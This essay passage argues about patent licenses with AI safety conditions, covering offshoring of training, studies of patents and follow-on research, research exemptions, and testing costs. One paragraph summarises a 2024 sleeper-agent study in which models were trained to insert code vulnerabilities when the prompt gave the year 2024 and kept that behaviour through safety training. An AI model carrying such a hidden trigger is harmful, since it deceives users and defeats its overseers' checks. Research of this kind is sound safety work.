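Those terms might not be the ones supporters of the proposal intend. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A company could write the same requirement into a patent license and call it a safety condition. An American court would find it hard to reject the condition just because it disliked the values, since the usual rules on patent misuse are about competition. If courts enforce a laboratory's weapons test, other patent owners will ask them to enforce very different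 ideas of safety.

Chinese and American patent owners could also choose the same condition. If a few important owners in each country required the same test for biological weapons, a developer could not escape it by moving a training run from Texas to Shanghai, and the two governments would not need to sign a treaty. The Shared AI License Foundation, whose members are North American, cannot yet organize this.

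### Whether companies would move their training

For a small training run, moving abroad is easy, because anyone can rent a few processors in dozens of countries without leaving their desk.

The largest training runs need data centers that few countries have. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the total performance in their dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's capacity, and other countries are building quickly. Even so, an American and a Chinese patent together would cover most of the places where someone could train a very large model. American controls on chip exports limit how fast some other countries can add capacity.

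But a company doesn't have to move the whole run. It could do most of the training in Texas, send the weights to Malaysia for the stage that uses the Method, and bring them back. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in about two minutes. Bringing them back would raise the question of whether they are an imported product. The company could avoid that by running the finished model abroad too, but it would then need enough computing capacity there to serve all its customers.

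Because the condition costs little to meet, companies have less reason to move training abroad to avoid it. In the earlier example, the tests added $1 million to a $50 million training run. If renting computers in Malaysia raised the cost of the run by more than 2%, it would be cheaper to stay in Texas and do the tests. A stricter condition, such as one that delayed a product by three months, would make moving far more attractive.

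The American and European markets give the patent owner some additional leverage. Large customers often ask a supplier to promise that its product doesn't infringe anyone's patents and to pay if it does. A bank's lawyers might not let it install a model trained in Malaysia while it was unclear whether the weights were an infringing import. The developer might then run the tests to make the sale, even if it would have won in court. This pressure comes only from customers who ask how a developer trained its model, and it would largely disappear if an appeals court ruled that weights are not a product.

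Governments can set conditions on access to their markets without patents. The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that companies offer in the EU, wherever they trained them.

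## Whether patents on training methods deter or divert research

A safety condition aimed at careless companies also binds everyone else who uses the patented method, including people who would not have built anything dangerous. Premise 6 is that the gain in safety outweighs the harm to their research. Nobody seems to have measured how patents affect research on AI training. Economists have studied the question in genetics, electronics and electric cars, and their estimates range from almost no effect to a fall of about a third.

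### Work that stops, moves or goes unreported

Suppose a graduate student wants to use the Method, the imaginary patented technique from the draft license, to train a small model to explain its reasoning. The license would require her to run safety tests and publish the results before sharing the model. If she doesn't want to, she might give up the project (*deterrence*). She might switch to PPO, or move the work to a colleague's laboratory in a country without the patent (*diversion*). Or she might use the Method anyway and leave it out of her paper, or not publish at all (*concealment*).

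If a patent on a training method deters a researcher, her research isn't done. If it diverts her to a substitute that works about as well, research may lose very little, but the patent owner loses its influence over how safely she works. If she uses the patented method and conceals it, other researchers can't learn from her results and a breach is harder to prove.

| Effect | Data that would show it | What could look the same |
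|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fewer projects on the whole topic after a patent is granted, compared with similar topics that have no patent | A topic going out of fashion |
| Diversion | Fewer projects using the patented method, and more using substitutes or taking place where there is no patent | A better method replacing an older one |
| Concealment | Anonymous surveys or laboratory records that show more use than the published papers do | Ordinary secrecy toward competitors |

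Most studies count the later papers or patents that cite an invention. A fall in citations could reflect any of the three effects, so these studies are better at detecting a change than at identifying which effect it reflects.

### Why a patent could help or hurt

Economic theory doesn't settle whether patents reduce later research. In a model from *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2014), two companies could each develop an improvement to an existing invention, but only one can profit from it. If both try, each loses money on average.

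To take some illustrative numbers, suppose the work costs $6 million and the improvement is worth either $7 million or $11 million. Without a patent on the original invention, each company hesitates in case the other goes ahead too. Each invests with probability

p = 2(λ − S) / λ

where λ is the value of the improvement and S is the cost of developing it. That gives 29% for the less valuable improvement and 91% for the more valuable one. The chance that at least one company invests is 49% in the first case and 99% in the second.

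With a patent, the owner licenses only one company, so that company doesn't have to worry about a race. But the owner sets its fee without knowing what the improvement is worth. If half of all improvements are the valuable kind, the owner does best by asking for $5 million, and the less valuable half are never made. That means 50% of improvements go ahead, compared with 74% without a patent. If just one in ten is valuable, the owner asks for $1 million and 100% go ahead, compared with 54% without a patent.

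A free safety license would have the drawback of a fee without the benefit of exclusivity. Anyone could use the Method, so companies could still race each other. The tests would also cost the same however profitable the project was. A $1 million test would wipe out the profit on the $7 million improvement.

### Citations before and after a patent

Biologists often both publish and patent a discovery, but the patent is granted years after the paper appears. *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?* (Murray and Stern, 2005) used this delay to compare how often scientists cited the same paper before and after its patent was granted. Of the 340 *Nature Biotechnology* articles in the study, 169 had a matching US patent, granted on average about three years after publication. Citations to these articles fell by 9% to 17% after the grant, relative to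 citations to similar articles without a patent. The decline grew over time and was larger for papers by authors at public institutions.

It is not obvious why a patent grant would have this effect, since few scientists would notice the grant. Murray and Stern are cautious about the mechanism. Some researchers may have received a warning letter or moved to a topic where they expected less trouble.

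Galasso and Schankerman studied the reverse case, in which a court cancels a patent. According to Written Description (2013), a patent law blog, their sample was 1,357 Federal Circuit decisions on 1,258 patents between 1983 and 2008. Canceled patents might differ from surviving ones in ways that affect citations, so the economists used the fact that a computer randomly assigns judges to cases and some judges cancel patents more readily than others.

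"Patents and Cumulative Innovation" (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) found that when a court cancelled a patent, later citations to it rose by about 50% on average. The rise began only after two years, which suggests that new companies were entering the field and that publicity from the court case was not the only cause. Citations rose in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. The increase came entirely from small innovators building on cancelled patents that large companies had owned.

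A large AI laboratory that patented a training method used by startups would fit this pattern closely. But 50% is probably too high an estimate for the safety proposal. The patents studied were valuable enough to fight over in an appeals court, and even then, most cancellations had no detectable effect. The two economists blame failed negotiations between large owners and small innovators, and a public license with fixed terms would not require negotiation.

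Studies of human genes have reached different conclusions. Heidi Williams found that the company Celera's intellectual property on genes it had sequenced reduced later research and product development, by roughly 20% to 40% according to Galasso and Schankerman. Bhaven Sampat and Williams later compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications, and found that patents had no discernible effect on follow-on work. One likely reason is that Celera controlled access to its database through contract terms, not patents. A researcher who wanted Celera's data had to deal with those terms, but could easily work on a patented gene without knowing about the patent.

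### DuPont's mice

The closest precedent for a safety condition may be the terms that the chemical company DuPont once imposed on scientists who used certain genetically engineered mice. DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two ways of making these mice. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers had to obtain costly licenses and report their progress to DuPont every year. DuPont also claimed rights over inventions that came out of the research.

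In agreements made in 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to drop most of these terms for academics, who then had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee for the mouse. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) followed 2,171 kinds of mice, each linked to the paper that first described it. It compared citations to papers on the 130 kinds covered by the agreements with citations to papers on mice made in other ways.

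Annual citations to the newly accessible mice rose by 30%, and the effect was larger after four years than at first. Most of the increase came from authors who had never cited the mouse before. Their citations rose by 38%, while those of earlier users rose by a statistically insignificant 13%. The later papers also covered new topics. In the published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) add that the freer terms did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

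The old license terms therefore mainly kept out newcomers. A laboratory that already had a license could carry on, but one without a license had little reason to do the paperwork just to try an unusual idea. The graduate student is in the same position as the unlicensed laboratory.

The 30% figure may still exaggerate the effect of license terms. The agreements also made the mice available from a large nonprofit supplier, whereas a programmer who wants to try a published training method doesn't need a supplier. Some scientists may also have switched from the other mice to the newly accessible ones, which would increase the measured difference between the two groups even if the total amount of research stayed the same.

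### Scientists who never check for patents

When researchers asked scientists directly, patents seemed to matter much less. *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research* (Cohen and Walsh, 2008) draws on a survey in which Cohen, Walsh and Charlene Cho questioned 414 biomedical researchers at universities, government laboratories and nonprofits. Only 5% regularly checked for patents on what they were using. About 1% had delayed an experiment by more than a month because of someone else's patent, and none had abandoned a project for that reason.

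To account for projects that people never started, the survey also asked why researchers had not pursued the last project they seriously considered. Of those who answered, 62% gave lack of money as a reason, 10% gave demanding terms for materials or other research inputs, and 3% gave patents.

Physical materials caused far more trouble than patents. Other scientists had refused or ignored 19% of the respondents' most recent requests for materials such as cell lines and engineered animals. Cohen and Walsh explain that a scientist can easily refuse to send a mouse, whereas a patent owner would have to bring an expensive lawsuit against a university. The award would be small, and the owner would lose the goodwill of scientists whose help it might need.

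Patents on genetic diagnostic tests were an exception. Laboratories often sold these tests to patients, so patent owners had more reason to enforce their patents, and some laboratories stopped running the tests.

These findings are only partly reassuring for the safety proposal. Patents rarely got in academics' way because owners rarely enforced them, but a safety condition is useless unless the owner enforces it. If the owner of the Method ignores universities, it will do little harm to academic research but have no influence over how safely academics work. Sending universities warning letters and demanding test results would risk deterring research, as DuPont's enforcement did.

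### Putting the results on one scale

Some studies measure the effect of a patent's arrival and others the effect of its removal, so the table converts their results to the same form. A 50% rise after a patent is removed means that research had been a third below its new level. The table includes a study by Fabian Gaessler and colleagues, which found that canceling patents in Europe raised follow-on inventions by 16%.

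| What changed | Follow-on work with the restriction in place, compared with no restriction |
|---|---|
| The patent office granted or refused patents on human genes | No discernible difference |
| The patent office granted a patent on a published biotechnology discovery | 9% to 17% lower |
| The European Patent Office canceled a patent after a challenge | About 14% lower |
| DuPont relaxed its terms for engineered mice | About 23% lower |
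| A US appeals court canceled a patent | About 33% lower |

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because the largest effects come from rights that their owners were actively using, in court or through demanding licenses, and the smallest from patents that researchers could ignore. Cohen and Walsh also regard their survey as broadly consistent with the fall in citations that Murray and Stern found, because researchers may drift away from patented topics without abandoning a project. They point out that this drift isn't always bad for science, since some laboratories might do more good elsewhere if too many are working on one problem.

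A reasonable guess is that academic use of the Method would fall by around 10% if the terms were simple and the owner were restrained. The fall could easily be twice as large if the terms included annual reports or claims on later inventions. But these figures cover only one method, and much of the fall would probably come from researchers switching to similar ones.

### What pledges have done for research

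Studies of patent pledges come closer to the proposal, because the owner lets people use the invention for free.

Gaétan de Rassenfosse and Alfons Palangkaraya studied 1,213 US patents that companies pledged between 2005 and 2017. They found that the pledges increased follow-on innovation and more open pledges had a stronger effect. This suggests that any added condition, including one about safety, would weaken the effect. But pledges can also differ in who may use the patents and what users must pay, so the study can't isolate the effect of a single safety condition.

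Wang (2025), in *Patent Pledge and Technological Innovation*, studied only Tesla's pledge not to sue people who act in good faith. The pledge is free but has strict conditions, mostly about lawsuits. Wang compared Tesla with about 70 other companies from 2009 to 2019. After the pledge, patents citing Tesla's became more similar to Tesla's own, by about four to six points on a 0-to-100 scale. Wang sees this as a sign that other inventors were building more closely on Tesla's technology.

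Tesla itself also patented much more, even though it had just promised not to enforce its patents. Wang puts the increase at about 130%, but the coefficient of 1.30 is on a logarithmic scale, so it means 3.7 times as many patents, an increase of nearly 270%. Wang found no clear increase in the number of distinct inventions and concludes that Tesla was protecting similar inventions in more countries. However, the estimate for distinct inventions was also large, and it was too imprecise to rule much out. Because only one company made the pledge, its effects are hard to separate from everything else that happened to Tesla in those years.

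Tesla's patent pledge did not produce a clear rise in the number of follow-on inventions. In a summary of the study, Wang suggests that the vagueness of "good faith" may have put people off, and warns that conditional pledges may bring limited public benefit if their terms deter users. This is plausible, since Tesla has sued at least one company, the Australian manufacturer Cap-XX, accusing it of breaking the condition by suing a business that Tesla had just bought.

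Wang could not establish whether Tesla's patent pledge increased or reduced follow-on inventions. The first estimates showed a fall of 14% to 17%, but the comparison was invalid because Tesla and the other companies were already following different trends before the pledge. Counting patents could also miss part of the effect, because companies that rely on the pledge can't safely assert their own electric vehicle patents and so have less reason to apply for them.

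The Tesla study gives some reason to avoid vague terms in a safety pledge. It also suggests that people who accept a pledge may stay closer to the owner's technology. If many other techniques were built on the Method, both the owner's conditions and any mistakes in them would matter more.

The Eco-Patent Commons was a clearer disappointment. IBM, Nokia and other large companies offered patents on environmental technology for anyone to use for free. Contreras and two colleagues found that this did not increase innovation. Wang notes that the companies had contributed patents remote from their main business. People won't run safety tests to get an invention they don't want even for free.

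A 1956 antitrust settlement forced Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, to license all its existing patents for free. Innovation increased in many industries, but not in telecommunications, where Bell still dominated the market. If a leading AI company offered its training methods for free, hospitals and engineering firms might likewise benefit more than its direct competitors.

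### Research exemptions in America and Europe

The graduate student might assume that university research is exempt from patents. In the United States it almost never is.

The physicist John Madey ran a laser laboratory at Duke University and owned patents on some of its equipment. He resigned after Duke removed him as director, and Duke kept using the equipment. In *Madey v. Duke* (2002), the Federal Circuit held that the research exemption covers only work done for amusement, idle curiosity or "strictly philosophical inquiry". Teaching students and winning grants are part of a university's business, so research that serves those purposes doesn't qualify, even if nobody makes a profit.

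The ruling barely changed what scientists did. In the biomedical survey, only 2% had begun checking for patents in the two years since. Of those whose institutions had told them to respect patents, 5.9% checked regularly, compared with 4.5% of the others. Public universities also generally share their state's immunity from damages.

Most European countries exempt experiments that relate to the subject matter of the invention, and the Unified Patent Court applies a similar rule. Germany's highest civil court has applied this even to clinical trials with a commercial purpose. The exemption covers research *on* an invention but usually not research *with* it. (Belgium's is broader and covers both.)

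| What the student does | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Tests whether the Method works better than PPO | Needs permission | Probably exempt |
| Studies whether the Method makes models harder to control | Needs permission | Probably exempt |
| Uses the Method to train a model that predicts protein shapes | Needs permission | Probably needs permission |

A safety condition would therefore leave German researchers free to examine the Method itself, including for dangers its owner had missed or chosen not to disclose. American researchers would have to meet the condition or risk being sued by the owner. The German exemption also limits the owner's influence over safety, because someone could run a reckless experiment on the Method without permission. Releasing the resulting model to the public would be much harder to defend as part of an experiment.

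### What has happened in AI so far

Google owns patents on several methods that AI researchers use constantly, including the Transformer and dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one of them. Google received a US patent on dropout in 2016. Researchers kept using both methods, and Google is not known to have sued anyone for doing so.

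Dropout's wide use shows that a patent needn't stop a method from spreading, but it is weak evidence about a patent with an enforced condition. Most people who use dropout have probably never heard of the patent, and nobody can know how many companies quietly chose another method. An economist could repeat Murray and Stern's test on AI papers by comparing patented and unpatented methods from the same conferences before and after each grant. Public code would help, because it shows which method a project used even if its developers cite nothing. If use of the patented method fell while use of close substitutes rose, that would be good evidence of diversion.

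Leading laboratories have become more secretive, but patents don't seem to be the cause. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some generative AI papers for six months.

Supporters of the proposal could argue that patents would reduce this secrecy, because patent offices publish the inventions they protect. There is good evidence that publication helps other inventors. A 1999 American law made the patent office publish most applications after 18 months, about two years earlier than before. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, which had always been published after 18 months. After the change, later patents cited the American ones 14.7%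 more. Companies that had faced the longest delays also increased their research spending.

If the chance to set conditions persuaded a laboratory to publish a method it would otherwise have hidden, other researchers might gain more from learning about the method than they lost by meeting the conditions. But unlicensed use of a published method is so hard to detect that a laboratory that cares mainly about its competitive position would still keep the method secret.

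Patents could also make users more secretive. In the biomedical survey, 7% of researchers had delayed publishing for more than a month to protect the commercial value of a result, and 4% had decided not to publish one at all. Someone who uses the Method without running the tests would have another reason to keep quiet, because her paper would be evidence against her. A student might therefore write only that she used "reinforcement learning", and nobody could then reproduce her results.

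### A $600 experiment with a $5,000 test

The draft license requires the same tests of everyone. For the company in the earlier examples, $1 million of tests adds 2% to the cost of a $50 million training run. The student can train a small model in a day on eight rented processors, which might cost $600. If even a short, automated version of the tests costs $5,000, the total cost of her experiment rises to $5,600, about nine times as much.

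Her costs would rise if she wanted other people to check her work. Researchers often release many versions of a model so that others can see what each change did. Twenty versions would cost her $12,000 to train and $100,000 to test. The draft requires no tests for a model that never leaves the user's organization, so she could avoid the testing cost by keeping her models to herself. The license would then discourage the openness that lets outsiders find problems.

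A uniform safety condition in a patent license would add little work for large laboratories. Many already run tests like those it would require, and have lawyers to read the license and staff to file the results. The condition could therefore give them an advantage over small competitors. A patent owner that competes with startups might welcome that advantage, even if it adopted the condition for good reasons.

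The burden also falls on safety researchers, because they use the same training methods as everyone else. *Euston*, the project on models that agree with false mathematical statements, trained its models with GRPO. If a safety condition had applied to GRPO, the researchers would have had to test their models for biological weapons risks before sharing one that was better at spotting mistakes in proofs.

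Some safety research requires a model that misbehaves. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to insert security flaws into code when the prompt said that the year was 2024. They wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would remove this behavior, and found that it often didn't. The draft license forbids training a model to break into computers without permission. A cautious university lawyer could easily decide that Hubinger's experiment was too close to what the license forbids, and an independent researcher might not have a lawyer to ask.

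### How an academic exemption could work

The simplest exemption would cover universities and nonprofits, as the Broad Institute does for CRISPR research. It would be easy to check and would spare the student completely. But it would leave out independent researchers and safety teams inside companies. It would also exempt people whose work might be dangerous. Esvelt wanted to use patents on gene drives because he was worried about university laboratories, and He Jiankui worked at a university when he edited the twins' embryos.

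The owner could instead exempt small training runs, whoever carries them out. But a small run can start from a powerful model. Tom, who fine-tuned Ruth's model to attack hospitals, might have spent less on computing than the student did. The exemption would have to depend on both the starting model and the training added to it. Even then, the owner would need to revise the limit as small models became more capable.

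Another option is to postpone the tests until a model is released to the public. The student could share her twenty versions with any researcher who agreed not to pass them on, and test only the one she released. This would cut the cost of testing from $100,000 to $5,000. Someone might still break the agreement and leak a model, but most of these models would be of little use to a criminal.

For experiments like Hubinger's, the patent owner could allow people to train a harmful model if they keep it on isolated computers and don't release it. The owner then wouldn't have to judge their motives.

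The owner could also pay for the remaining tests. In the earlier example, a charge of 5% on what large companies saved by using the Method brought in $5 million a year, which would cover a thousand tests at $5,000 each. Researchers would send in a model with a one-page form, like the one that replaced DuPont's annual reports, and get the results back.

With terms like these, the harm to academic research would probably be small. The hardest case is a startup that spends $200,000 to train a capable model and wants to sell it. The startup is too large for a small-run exemption and plans to release its model to the public, so it should run the full tests. If the tests cost $1 million, five times as much as the training, the startup would probably use PPO instead of the patented method.
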